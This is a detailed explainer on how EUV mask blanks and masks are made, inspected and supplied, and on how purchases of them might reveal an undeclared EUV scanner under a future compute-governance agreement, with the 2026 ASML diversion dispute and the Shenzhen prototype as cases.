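# EUV mask blanks, mask writers and mask inspection as evidence of undeclared EUV lithography

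## What an EUV mask is and how one is made

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest layers of advanced chips. An EUV scanner, a machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells, shines light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) onto a patterned mirror, called a mask, and projects a smaller image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer. A handful of other firms, mostly Japanese, make the unpatterned plates, called mask blanks. Separate plants draw patterns on the blanks with electron-beam machines called mask writers, then inspect the result. Anyone hiding an EUV scanner would still need masks for it, so purchases of blanks, mask writers and inspection tools might be evidence that the scanner exists.

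Governments have an interest in EUV lithography because the most advanced AI chips come from production lines with EUV scanners, and the supply of these chips limits how large an AI system a country can train and how widely it can run one. An agreement that capped advanced chipmaking might register every scanner because scanners are few, come from a single maker and limit how much a plant can print.

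Export controls already rely on the scarcity of scanners. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), US and allied controls have kept EUV machines out of China, and Huawei's chip output is a fraction of that of the US-led industry. But EUV is not strictly necessary. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2018 that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had begun 7-nanometre production that year with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use 193-nanometre light and have to build up the finest patterns in several steps. Chinese chipmakers are now buying and repurposing DUV machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

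The most complete outline of a register is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to keep a list of regulated chipmaking items. EUV scanners are in the first tier of the list, and EUV masks, blanks and pellicles (thin protective membranes) are in the second. Firms would have to declare transfers, inspectors would audit suppliers and chip plants, and inventory discrepancies could lead to penalties. The idea is still unusual. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds caps on chip production in only two. It adds that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would strengthen controls on the plants.

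*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a plant to bound its output. A scanner that exposes 185 wafers an hour, day and night, makes about 133,000 exposures in a thirty-day month. If a chip design has ten EUV layers, every wafer needs ten exposures, so that scanner can complete at most about 13,000 wafers in the month. Real scanners stop for maintenance and complete fewer. The bound holds only if the register of scanners is complete, and an undeclared scanner, whether diverted from a known owner or built in secret, makes it invalid.

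### Layers and masks

A chip is made of patterned layers, up to 100 in modern chips according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Chipmakers use EUV for the layers with the smallest features and DUV for the rest. To print a layer, the scanner uses light to project the mask's pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive resist. It prints the pattern on one rectangle of the wafer, moves the wafer, and prints the next copy, until copies cover the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern in or deposit material, and the wafer goes back for the next layer.

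A mask carries one fixed pattern, so each patterned layer of each design needs its own mask. Some layers need more than one, because a chipmaker may split a very dense pattern over several exposures. The masks for one design are called a mask set. Each mask can print many wafers, so demand for masks depends more on how many designs a plant prints than on how many wafers it makes.

EUV masks made up a very small share of mask shipments when the technology entered production. According to an industry survey that Semiconductor Engineering cited in 2018, 1,041 EUV masks shipped in 2017 and 2,185 in 2018, when shipments of all masks totaled about 587,000.

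The pattern on the mask is four times as large as the pattern on the chip, and the scanner's mirrors shrink it onto the wafer. A line 13 nanometres wide on the wafer, about the finest that the first production scanners could print, starts as a line 52 nanometres wide on the mask. The newest scanners, which ASML sells under the name High NA, gather light over a wider angle and shrink the image four times in one direction and eight times in the other. He and Zeng (2025) use these factors for their simulations in *Impact of Phase Defects on the Aerial Image*.

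### Why the mask is a mirror

A DUV mask works like a photographic slide. It is a plate of clear glass coated with an opaque film, usually chrome, and light passes through wherever the mask maker has removed the film.

That design fails at 13.5 nanometres because every solid, liquid and gas, including air, absorbs the light. Scanners cannot use lenses for the same reason, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that EUV machines instead use multilayer mirrors in a vacuum chamber. A see-through EUV mask could exist in theory, but MKS's *Extreme UV Photolithography*, a supplier's handbook, says it would have to be less than 100 nanometres thick. A standard mask plate is about 6.35 millimetres thick, more than 60,000 times that. So the mask has to reflect the light, and its pattern consists of bright areas of bare mirror and dark areas covered by an absorbing film.

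Because an EUV mask reflects light, the scanner illuminates it at 6 degrees from the perpendicular so that the incoming and outgoing beams don't overlap. The absorbing film has some height, so the slanted light casts a small shadow beside it. Reflection also loses light. A scanner typically has ten mirrors besides the mask, and each surface reflects about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it, so roughly 2 per cent remains after eleven reflections (0.7 to the eleventh power). A mask that reflects poorly slows the exposure of every wafer and reduces the plant's output.

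### The parts, from the bottom up

The base is a six-inch square plate of glass that hardly expands when it warms. Even the reflective parts of the mask absorb nearly a third of the light, and the heat would make ordinary glass swell and push the pattern out of place. A film of chromium nitride covers the back, where the scanner clamps the plate.

The multilayer on the front is the stack of molybdenum and silicon that makes the plate a mirror. He and Zeng use a typical figure of 40 pairs, each with 2.78 nanometres of molybdenum and 4.17 of silicon, for a total thickness of 278 nanometres. Other designs have up to about 50 pairs. One pair reflects very little, but light reflected from the next pair down travels about 13.9 nanometres further, there and back, which is close to one full wavelength inside these materials. The weak reflections therefore return in step and add up. Because the stack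 relies on this, it is easily disturbed. A bump or pit under it raises or lowers the layers and puts part of the reflected wave out of step. This is called a phase defect, and it can show up on the wafer.

A thin ruthenium cap protects the multilayer mirror when mask makers cut a pattern into the absorber above it. According to *EUV repair process optimization and integration*, the repair process etches an uncapped mirror much faster than the absorber. The cap improves the ratio of these etch rates by a factor of ten to a hundred, but earlier manufacturing steps can easily damage it.

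The absorber, usually a tantalum compound, goes on top. It is the only layer that carries the chip pattern.

### From blank to finished mask

Mask production begins in the blank factory. AGC and Hoya, both Japanese, were the two main blank suppliers when EUV entered production. According to AGC's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Mask Blanks*, the company makes the glass, polishes and washes it, deposits the films and adds the resist. This work uses polishers, cleaning baths and vacuum deposition machines. Before the cap and absorber go on, the supplier can scan the bare multilayer with an inspection tool that uses 13.5-nanometre light, because tools that use longer wavelengths miss phase defects. The supplier marks the positions of any defects and ships the blank to a mask shop.

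A mask shop makes masks one at a time and needs no scanner, while a chip plant, or fab, uses scanners to print wafers by the thousand. The two need not be near each other or have the same owner. Some chipmakers, such as Intel, own their mask shops, and merchant firms such as Photronics in the United States and Tekscend Photomask in Japan sell masks to many customers.

In the mask shop, software turns the chip design into instructions for an electron-beam mask writer, which draws the pattern in the resist. If the blank has defects, the shop shifts the whole pattern slightly so that absorber covers them. Newer writers use hundreds of thousands of beams at once and draw an EUV pattern far faster than older ones, which draw it shape by shape with a single beam.

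The next steps resemble ordinary chipmaking. A developer removes part of the resist, a plasma etcher cuts the exposed absorber down to the ruthenium cap, and the shop strips the remaining resist and cleans the plate. It also etches a frame, called the black border, through the multilayer around the pattern to keep stray light from reaching neighbouring rectangles on the wafer. The shop then measures the widths and positions of the lines with microscopes.

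The mask shop then inspects the mask at least three times, after patterning, after repair and after mounting a pellicle, according to Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 article *Searching For EUV Mask Defects*. At that time shops used tools with light of about 193 nanometres, which took three to five hours per mask, and slower electron-beam tools. No tool on the market could then inspect a patterned mask with EUV light. The Japanese company Lasertec now sells one, and its *EUV mask-related inspection systems* lists it among other tools for blank factories, mask shops and fabs.

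If inspection finds a flaw in the absorber, the shop repairs it with an electron-beam tool that removes material a few nanometres at a time. The shop then checks the repair, a step that Thomas Scheruebl of the German optics company Zeiss described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Experts at the Table*. Zeiss's AIMS instrument lights the mask with the same wavelength and angles as a scanner, and a camera records the image that the wafer would receive. The operator compares the repaired spot with an undamaged copy of the same feature. This kind of repair does not work on the multilayer, so the shop can only hide a flaw there or accept it.

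The last step, which is optional, is to fit a pellicle, a membrane that sits a little above the mask and catches particles before they can land on the pattern. DUV masks routinely carry a polymer pellicle. An EUV pellicle has to be extremely thin, and the version ASML offered in 2017 was a polysilicon film 50 nanometres thick. Chipmakers wanted it to pass at least 90 per cent of the light, but light crosses the pellicle twice, on its way to and from the mask, so at 90 per cent only 81 per cent survives. Fabs can run without pellicles if they accept a higher risk of particles.

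### In the fab

The finished mask goes to the fab, where staff inspect it again. They may also run a print check, in which they use the scanner to print some wafers with the new mask, then search the wafers with optical tools and electron microscopes for flaws that repeat in the same place. The check uses equipment that every EUV fab already has, but it takes up scanner time. Engineers at GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2017 that the method was workable early on but that they could not sustain it.

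Once the mask passes, it goes into the scanner and stays in service for as long as the fab needs that layer. Particles and contamination build up on both the pattern and the back of the plate, so the fab takes masks out at intervals to inspect them. A pellicle blocks the 193-nanometre light that ordinary inspection tools use, so the fab must either remove it or use a tool with EUV light, which passes through it. A dirty mask goes back to the mask shop for cleaning and then through inspection again.

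How often masks are checked again depends on the user. Toppan (now Tekscend) lists the usual triggers as a set dose of light or number of wafers, a period of time, or suspected damage. The list covers masks in general and gives no figures for EUV. Cleaning slowly wears down the ruthenium cap and can make the mirror less reflective, although the cap has survived more than 100 cleanings in laboratory tests.

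Most masks probably leave service because the chipmaker stops making the chip or revises the layer. The chipmaker may also withdraw a mask early if cleaning and repair no longer bring it back within limits. A mask's pattern can't be used for any other design, so the next chip needs new masks made from fresh blanks.

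## Two suspected cases of undeclared EUV, and four tests for indirect evidence

Undeclared EUV use means printing chips with an undeclared scanner, either an ASML machine diverted from another customer or one built in secret. A fab that under-reports wafers from a registered scanner is also cheating, but inspectors already know where that scanner is.

No agreement to register scanners is in force, so nobody yet has a duty to declare one. The closest thing to a register is ASML's own list of the machines it has made, and the nearest equivalent of a violation is a breach of export controls. Two recent suspected cases suggest how an undeclared scanner might look from outside. Both concern China, where ASML has never sold an EUV machine. In 2026 US officials suspected that one had got there anyway. A few months earlier, a news investigation had described a scanner built by a Chinese state project.

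The two cases need different methods of detection. A careful enough count should reveal a diverted machine, because it leaves a gap in its maker's records, but even a perfect count would miss a domestically built scanner that was never in those records.

### A diverted machine: the 2026 dispute over ASML

In the spring of 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told ASML's senior leaders that one of their EUV machines might be in China. Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip* first reported the talks on 19 June, citing people familiar with the meetings. Lutnick also discussed other topics, such as ASML's investments in the United States, and Bloomberg could not establish what had prompted him to raise the possibility of a machine in China.

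After a meeting in April, ASML drew up a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington. The document, which Bloomberg reviewed, lists 314 EUV machines in operation around the world and 26 decommissioned ones, with none in China. ASML told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*.

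ASML also argued that nobody could move one of these machines without its knowledge. It monitors them online, and the document claims that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity". Each machine is the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tons, and customers need ASML's help to relocate it. The machines also need constant upkeep from ASML staff. The German technology site heise online similarly argues in *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* that a Chinese firm that got hold of an ASML scanner would gain little from it without ASML's engineers, who help set up and maintain the machines.

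The monitoring should work well against theft from a working fab. A lost connection gives ASML a date, a place and a customer to question, though it doesn't prove diversion, because repairs and power cuts can also break the connection. Monitoring is presumably much less useful for the 26 decommissioned machines, which no longer run, so ASML has to rely on ordinary records and visits to track them. The upkeep argument is also weaker if China has recruited enough former ASML engineers to do some of the maintenance.

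The US government has published no evidence for its suspicion. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any. Senior administration officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that ASML had shipped special equipment for transporting EUV machines to China, along with components that could be used in the machines. They refused to show proof, citing the sensitivity of their information and sources, and would not say whether they had seen signs of an actual machine. They also would not explain why the government had not taken tougher action if they had such evidence.

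*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) quotes the company's statement that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component or equipment "specially designed" to be used in one. The denial does not cover general-purpose components that would also fit an EUV scanner, or parts that other firms resold. So ASML and the officials could both be right about components, though the alleged transport equipment is harder to explain this way.

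The Economist reported that people briefed on the American claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole ASML machine had reached China, but some believed that components might have, through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Gore-Langton (2026) points out in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that American officials have voiced this suspicion before without producing evidence. That history is a reason for doubt, although a government protecting a real intelligence source would behave much the same way.

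The Dutch government, which enforces the export controls on ASML, did not open a case. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told reporters in June that the customs service would be responsible for any investigation, and told The Economist on 2 July that there was none at that time. An internal note from his ministry dated 3 July, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes the Bloomberg article as sharing "geruchten" (rumours) about EUV technology in China.

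A member of parliament had asked whether Washington had shared concrete evidence and whether the government had any reason to believe it. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, replied on 10 July that the authorities act when there is cause for enforcement, and that there was none at the time. He would not discuss in public what other countries had shared. The lack of an investigation suggests that Washington had given the Dutch nothing they considered worth pursuing. But the Netherlands has a large economic stake in ASML, so its inaction is only modest evidence that the claim was wrong.

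The public evidence had not changed by late November, when *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) repeated the June allegation and ASML's denial without adding to either. According to *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (dpa-AFX, 2026), attention had moved to the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to adopt US-style export controls, and Congress might pass it in December.

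### Why ASML had to prove a negative

Bloomberg described ASML as trying to "prove a negative", and it was unclear what information would have satisfied Washington. If the accusation had named a serial number, a fab or a shipping date, ASML could easily have tested it by trying to locate the machine. Without such details, it could only try to show that all of its machines were somewhere else.

A count could in principle settle part of the question by showing that no complete ASML scanner is in China. A trusted inspector would have to visit all 340 of the 180-ton machines, confirm their identities, and confirm that ASML had made no others. The job is finite but would be disruptive, since the machines are in the plants of companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which guard their processes closely. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside ASML has done such a count, so the figure of 340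 relies on the company's own statements.

Even a verified count of ASML's scanners would not establish whether China has an EUV scanner, which is what Washington cares about. Someone could copy a scanner, or assemble one from spare parts and salvage, and ASML's total would still be 340. Ruling that out would mean searching China for a machine that might not exist, in places China has no obligation to open. Under an agreement, inspectors could use a register to check the scanners listed on it, but they would need other evidence to find one that had never been listed.

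### A scanner built in secret: the Shenzhen prototype

The best public account of such a scanner is Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). According to Reuters, a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team first tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, then made theirs many times larger to get more power. The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced working chips when Reuters published. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

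The central claims come from two unnamed people who Reuters said had knowledge of the project. A third person confirmed that the electronics company Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes around the project, and another source confirmed that recruits received false identity papers. Reuters also checked government recruitment policies, patent filings and auction listings. These documents show that China was seeking EUV expertise and that old ASML equipment was on sale there, but they don't show that the prototype exists or works. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to requests for comment.

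Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that such a machine was technically feasible and that the question was timing. He said it would be meaningful progress if the light source were powerful and reliable enough and did not create too much contamination. Reuters gave no figures for any of these, so its report doesn't show how close the prototype is to printing anything.

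Producing the light is an early step. The sources told Reuters that optics were the main weakness, because the researchers had struggled to get mirrors like those of Zeiss, ASML's supplier. If one of those mirrors were the size of the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online. The parts must also work together despite heat, vibration and contamination, which War on the Rocks considers harder than making any single part.

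ASML had a prototype in 2001 and installed machines at research partners from 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2018 and 2019. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the technology works and, if Reuters is right, of having colleagues who helped to build it. The sources said that the team also salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Two sources said that the Chinese prototype contains export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

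Estimates since then have mostly been later than the official target. The Economist reported in July 2026 that most industry experts considered 2028 unrealistic and thought a fully functional machine could be a decade away, although they conceded that China was moving faster than they had expected. Analysts at the bank UBS used patents for light sources and lasers to estimate that China's lithography was at roughly the stage ASML had reached in 2004, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. If the optics are further behind, as Reuters' sources said, this comparison may overstate China's progress.

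ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that major Chinese competition was still unlikely, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). He has a commercial interest in reassuring them, but China's progress with older technology also suggests it has far to go. A July story on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext (2026) cited Chinese plans to make five immersion DUV scanners, the most advanced pre-EUV type, in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 such machines in 2025. The story listed EUV among the tools that China could neither make nor obtain.

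kdwalmsley writes in the newsletter *Chip Wars Update* that another Chinese company exhibited an EUV machine in Shanghai, with 90 per cent of its parts from domestic sources. Exhibiting a machine is poor evidence that it can print wafers, so the claim needs better support before it changes the estimates.

Whatever its technical state, the Shenzhen project is the closest known example of a country trying to hide an EUV programme. Recruits used false names even with colleagues, some staff lived on site during the week with restricted phone access, and teams did not know what other teams were doing. Until people talked about the project, outsiders could see only fragments, such as patents on EUV light sources, unusually generous job offers to lithography researchers and auctions of old ASML equipment, each of which has an ordinary explanation.

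The Economist compares the possible loss of Dutch technology to the case of A. Q. Khan, the scientist who stole blueprints from a Dutch laboratory in the 1970s and used them to start Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The comparison fits the Shenzhen prototype better than it fits a stolen scanner, because Khan took knowledge out of the country, and counting the centrifuges in the Netherlands would not have exposed him.

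### Four tests for indirect evidence

Any working scanner, diverted or home-made, needs a good deal of other equipment to make chips. ASML (2025) wrote to the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur that a chipmaker needs machines from several other suppliers, in countries such as the United States and Japan, as well as its own. Each of those machines, and each material they use up, might be indirect evidence of a hidden scanner. The strength of that evidence depends on four properties: necessity, specificity, independence and visibility.

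Necessity is how far a process, here EUV production, depends on an item. A gas-centrifuge plant, for example, cannot enrich uranium without uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the centrifuges spin. The absence of a truly necessary item is also evidence, because a country that has none of it is not running the process. Most items are only partly necessary, since a plant may be able to use a slower tool and accept more faults. A country may also need an item without having to buy it, as when it makes its own hexafluoride.

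An item must also be specific to EUV, meaning that it has few or no other uses. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US officials claimed that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but American investigators concluded after the war that the tubes were most likely meant for artillery rockets. Much of the equipment in an EUV fab also has other uses. A plasma etcher, for example, works just as well in a line that uses only DUV scanners, and China has many such lines. Even an item used only for EUV may be weak evidence in Taiwan or South Korea, where chipmakers run EUV scanners openly and have good reason to buy it. The same item would be much stronger evidence in China, where the only known EUV work is research. Necessity and specificity together largely determine the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a sign is if there is an undeclared scanner than if there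 is none.

The test of independence is whether a sign can still appear when the signs from the scanner itself have been hidden. In 2009 seismometers recorded North Korea's second nuclear test although monitoring stations picked up no radioactive gas from it, because the shock wave travelled through the ground whether or not the gas escaped. The transport equipment that US officials accused ASML of shipping would do badly on this test. It may have little use besides moving EUV machines, but it would probably travel with the scanner or shortly before it, and whoever disguised one shipment could disguise the other. A supply that continues for years after the scanner has arrived, through different companies, gives the hidden programme more chances to make a mistake.

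The last test is visibility, or whether anyone outside the hidden programme would see the item being bought, made or used. In 2003 officials stopped a German-owned ship on its way to Libya and found centrifuge parts for a secret nuclear programme. If Libya had made the parts at home, there would have been no cargo to search. Purchases abroad are usually easier to see than domestic production, but a buyer can obscure them by using intermediary companies, as Reuters' account shows. A supplier may know of an order for years without learning where the goods end up. Visibility therefore depends on the buyer's options, and it would fall sharply if Chinese firms learned to make the mask tools that China now imports.

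## EUV mask blanks: how they are made and whether EUV production can do without bought ones

Every EUV mask starts as a blank, so every EUV line needs blanks, but a hidden line may not have to buy them. A country that coats its own places no orders for blanks that a supplier could report, so the value of blanks as evidence depends on how hard they are to make. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the multilayer almost free of defects, which is much harder than making a plate that reflects EUV light.

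### From glass to coated plate

The glass is silica with a little titanium dioxide, which cancels nearly all of its thermal expansion. Ordinary fused silica grows by about half a millionth of its length for each degree of warming. One degree would therefore widen a 100-millimetre pattern by 50 nanometres, or about 12 on the wafer after the scanner shrinks the image, which is nearly the width of the finest lines. The low-expansion glass grows about a hundred times less. Telescope makers use similar glass for large mirrors, so a purchase of it is only weak evidence of EUV lithography.

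The blank maker polishes the plate with a fine abrasive slurry and then removes the remaining high spots one by one. The plate has to be very flat because the light arrives at a slant. If part of the mask sits 50 nanometres too high, a ray at 6 degrees meets it about 5 nanometres to one side (50 × tan 6°), and the pattern on the wafer moves by a quarter of that, 1.3 nanometres. AGC gives a flatness figure of 50 nanometres for both sides of its blanks. The back has to be flat too because the scanner pulls the plate against a flat clamp by electrostatic force, and a lump on the back bends the front.

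The chromium nitride film on the back conducts electricity so that the clamp can grip the plate. Applied Materials, an American chip equipment maker that was developing its own blanks in 2018, told Semiconductor Engineering that its harder version of this film creates fewer defects.

After washing, the plate goes into a vacuum chamber to be coated with the multilayer. Blank makers favour ion beam deposition, in which a beam of ions hits a block of molybdenum or silicon and knocks off atoms that settle on the plate. The machine alternates between the two materials until it has laid down 80 to 100 films. The ion source stands well away from the plate, which helps keep particles off the plate.

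The best-known machines for this step come from the American company Veeco. When S&S Tech, a South Korean blank maker, was preparing to install them, Jinho Ahn of Hanyang University told the Korean trade publication TheElec that no company could make EUV blanks without Veeco's machines. He also said that most Japanese blank makers used Veeco equipment, so at least one may not have.

The maker then adds the cap and the absorber. AGC developed its newer capping process with Sematech, an American chip-industry research consortium, so that the cap would survive wet chemicals and heating. Some newer absorbers are designed to reflect a little light, out of step with the light from the bright areas, to sharpen the edges of the printed lines. The maker can also add the resist. Finally, it inspects the plates and sorts them by the number and size of their defects.

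### Why the layers must be so even

A single boundary between molybdenum and silicon reflects only about 0.15 per cent of EUV light, so the mirror works only if the reflections from all the layer pairs return in phase. Each pair must therefore be half a wavelength thick. That is about 6.95 nanometres, rather than the 6.75 it would be in a vacuum, because the wavelength is about 3 per cent longer in the stack.

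Small errors in thickness add up. If every pair is 1 per cent too thick, an error of 0.07 nanometres (less than a third of the width of a silicon atom), light from the fortieth pair travels 5.6 nanometres too far (2 × 40 × 0.07). That is about 0.4 of a wavelength, so the light returns almost 150 degrees out of step with light from the top. The deepest pairs matter less because little light reaches them. Even so, the stack reflects best at about 13.6 nanometres, while the scanner's other mirrors do so at 13.5.

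Reflectivity must also be the same across the plate, because the resist gets more light where the mask is brighter, and the same line then prints at a different width in different parts of the chip. A plate that is evenly dim does less harm. If it reflects 63 per cent of the light instead of 70, the scanner has to expose each wafer for about 11 per cent longer, which would probably be acceptable for a hidden production line.

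### Why a one-nanometre bump matters

Suppose a bump of height *h* on the glass lifts all the layers above it by the same amount. Light that hits the raised area turns back sooner, so its path is shorter by *h* on the way in and by *h* on the way out, or 2*h* in total. One wavelength of path is a full cycle of 2π radians, so the phase shift is

φ = 2π × 2*h* / λ = 4π*h* / λ

where λ is the wavelength. For a bump of 1 nanometre at 13.5 nanometres, φ is 0.93 radians, or about 53 degrees. A pit of the same depth gives the same shift in the other direction. With 193-nanometre light, a 1-nanometre bump on a mirror would shift the phase by less than 4 degrees.

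The finest detail that a standard scanner can resolve is about 52 nanometres wide on the mask. In a rough model, if a bump covers a fraction *f* of a bright spot of that size, the shifted and unshifted light partly cancel, and the spot loses a fraction 2*f*(1 − *f*)(1 − cos φ) of its brightness. The table uses *f* = ¼, which corresponds to a bump about 26 nanometres wide.

| Height of bump (nm) | Phase shift | Light lost from the spot |
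|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 4% |
| 1 | 53° | 15% |
| 2 | 107° | 48% |
| 3.375 (a quarter wavelength) | 180° | 75% |

The model leaves out focus and the surrounding pattern. It also assumes the layers copy the bump exactly, when in practice they can flatten or widen it. But it explains why a particle a few nanometres high, harmless on most surfaces, can break a line on the wafer.

Roughness does similar damage across the whole plate. A rough surface scatters about (4πσ/λ)² of the light, where σ is the typical height of the roughness and λ is the wavelength, 13.5 nanometres for EUV. A roughness of 0.15 nanometres scatters about 2 per cent of the light, and 0.5 nanometres would scatter about 20 per cent.

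Semiconductor Engineering distinguishes these buried phase defects from amplitude defects, which are surface particles and pits that change the brightness directly. Cleaning can sometimes remove a surface particle, but not a buried one.

### Placing the pattern over the defects

The mask shop's software tries many small shifts of the whole pattern, and sometimes slight rotations, until absorber covers every serious buried defect. It uses the defect positions that the blank maker measured from reference marks on the plate. The scanner corrects for the shift when it loads the mask.

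The method works well for a few defects but breaks down quickly as the number rises. If absorber covers a share *c* of the pattern, the chance that one random placement hides *n* small defects is about *c* to the power *n*. With half the plate covered, the chance is 1 in 32 for five defects, so the software will soon find a placement that works. The chance falls to about 1 in 1,000 for ten defects and about 1 in a million for twenty.

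Hiding defects under the absorber is easier on layers that are mostly dark, such as those that print only small contact holes. But even with 80 per cent of the plate covered, the chance of hiding all of twenty defects is only about 1 in 90. These estimates are optimistic, because a defect wider than the absorber line above it will stick out on both sides, and any error in the recorded position has the same effect as making the defect bigger.

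Suppliers had cut defects per blank from hundreds to single figures by 2018, according to Semiconductor Engineering. That was usually few enough to work around by shifting the pattern, which could not work with hundreds. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, told the publication that a mask could tolerate a few multilayer defects if all were small enough.

### Scarcity and price

Even a good factory makes few blanks with almost no defects. If its plates average five defects each, and the defects fall at random, about 1 plate in 150 will have none (e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent) and about 1 in 8 will have two or fewer. The factory sells the best plates for production, and sells the others for research and testing or scraps them. This fits the market in 2018, when Semiconductor Engineering found plenty of blanks with loose specifications and a likely shortage of blanks with tight ones.

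Analysts told the publication that a tightly specified blank, inspected with EUV light, cost more than $100,000, about ten times as much as a blank for DUV masks. Looser grades cost far less. HK01's *晶片產業之戰* gave the same figures in July 2026, in wording so similar that it was probably repeating the analysts' estimate. The manufacturers do not publish prices. In 2018 Geoff Akiki, who ran Hoya's blank business, expected prices to fall as the technology matured.

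Samsung's purchases suggest that the average price is now below $100,000, or else that market researchers underestimate the market. Samsung will use about 5,500 EUV blanks in 2026, according to *消息称豪雅空白 EUV 掩膜产能有限，影响三星电子芯片扩产*, a summary of a November TheElec report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. At $100,000 each, they would cost $550 million. MarketPublishers' *Global EUV Mask Blanks Market Research Report 2026* (2026) puts the entire world market in 2025 at $591 million, and Samsung is far from the whole market, since TSMC runs more EUV scanners.

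### Hoya, AGC and a late entrant

Hoya and AGC supply almost all of the world's EUV blanks, but published estimates disagree about which is larger. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, a market research report, puts AGC's share above 59 per cent and the two companies' combined share at about 93 per cent. Its figures include research samples and low-volume products, and its summary does not explain how it calculated the shares. TheElec, as relayed by IT之家, puts Hoya's share above 70 per cent and says Samsung used to buy eight blanks from Hoya for every two from AGC. Samsung now depends on Hoya even more.

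The companies' own statements suggest that Hoya leads AGC. Hoya's *Review of Operations* for the year to March 2026 claims an "exceptionally high market share" and calls the company the primary supplier for the most advanced EUV processes. In AGC's *Semiconductor-related Business Briefing* (2026), executives claimed a high share in mask blanks but did not say it was the largest. They said AGC's EUV blank sales reached 40 billion yen in 2024, fell in 2025 when one customer's demand dropped, and were recovering in 2026.

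That sales figure allows a rough test of the two estimates. If AGC's 40 billion yen were 59 per cent of the market, Hoya's share would be at most 34 per cent, or about 23 billion yen a year. If Hoya has 70 per cent and AGC at most 30, Hoya's sales are at least 93 billion yen. Hoya plans to spend about 42 billion yen on the first phase of a new EUV blank plant in Singapore, and expects demand to grow by a little over 10 per cent a year. That investment would be reasonable for a business with sales of 93 billion yen, but strange for one with sales of 23 billion.

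The market research also conflicts with AGC's sales. QYResearch's *EUV光罩基板的全球市場* puts the entire world market in 2024 at $259 million, but AGC's sales of 40 billion yen were worth about $265 million at that year's average exchange rate of about 151 yen to the dollar. Market shares based on such estimates therefore deserve little weight.

Both companies are short of capacity or expanding. AGC (2023) announced plans to raise its capacity by about 30 per cent by 2025. Hoya's Singapore plant will not open until its 2028 financial year, and IT之家 reports that one new plant may not be enough. In November 2026, 东方财富网's *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (2026) reported that Samsung had asked Hoya for more EUV blanks for 2027, and that Hoya could not fully meet the request because other chipmakers' demand was also rising fast. Suppliers therefore have little reason to take on an unfamiliar customer, so a hidden line would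 probably have to get blanks through an existing buyer.

S&S Tech is the closest to becoming a third supplier. It was founded in 2001 and already sells DUV blanks to the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. S&S Tech's *Investors Relations* (2026) gives 2020 as the start of its EUV blank development and lists 2023 and 2024 as the years for controlling defects. Jang (2021), in *S&S Tech focusing on removing defects on EUV blank mask*, reported that the company was aiming for mass production in 2024.

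S&S Tech completed a dedicated EUV centre in Yongin only in October 2025, after investing about 100 billion won (some $70 million), according to Asia Business Daily's *S&S Tech Completes "Yongin EUV-dedicated Center"*. In early 2026 Tsai and Kuo, in *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process*, expected Samsung to start using S&S Tech's blanks as early as the second quarter. In November Samsung was still doing its final evaluation of them. Applied Materials has been even slower. Eight years after it showed its plans, the market research names only Hoya and AGC as able to deliver commercially.

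### Could a hidden line make its own blanks?

An EUV scanner can use blanks from any maker, as long as they are the standard size, lie flat on the clamp and reflect well at 13.5 nanometres. A country with a hidden scanner could therefore do without bought blanks if it could make its own with few enough defects.

A serious state programme could readily do the coating. Physicists have made molybdenum-silicon mirrors since the 1980s, for telescopes and laboratory EUV sources. A country that builds its own scanners must coat about ten mirrors for each one, so a project like the one Reuters described in Shenzhen would need much of this skill anyway.

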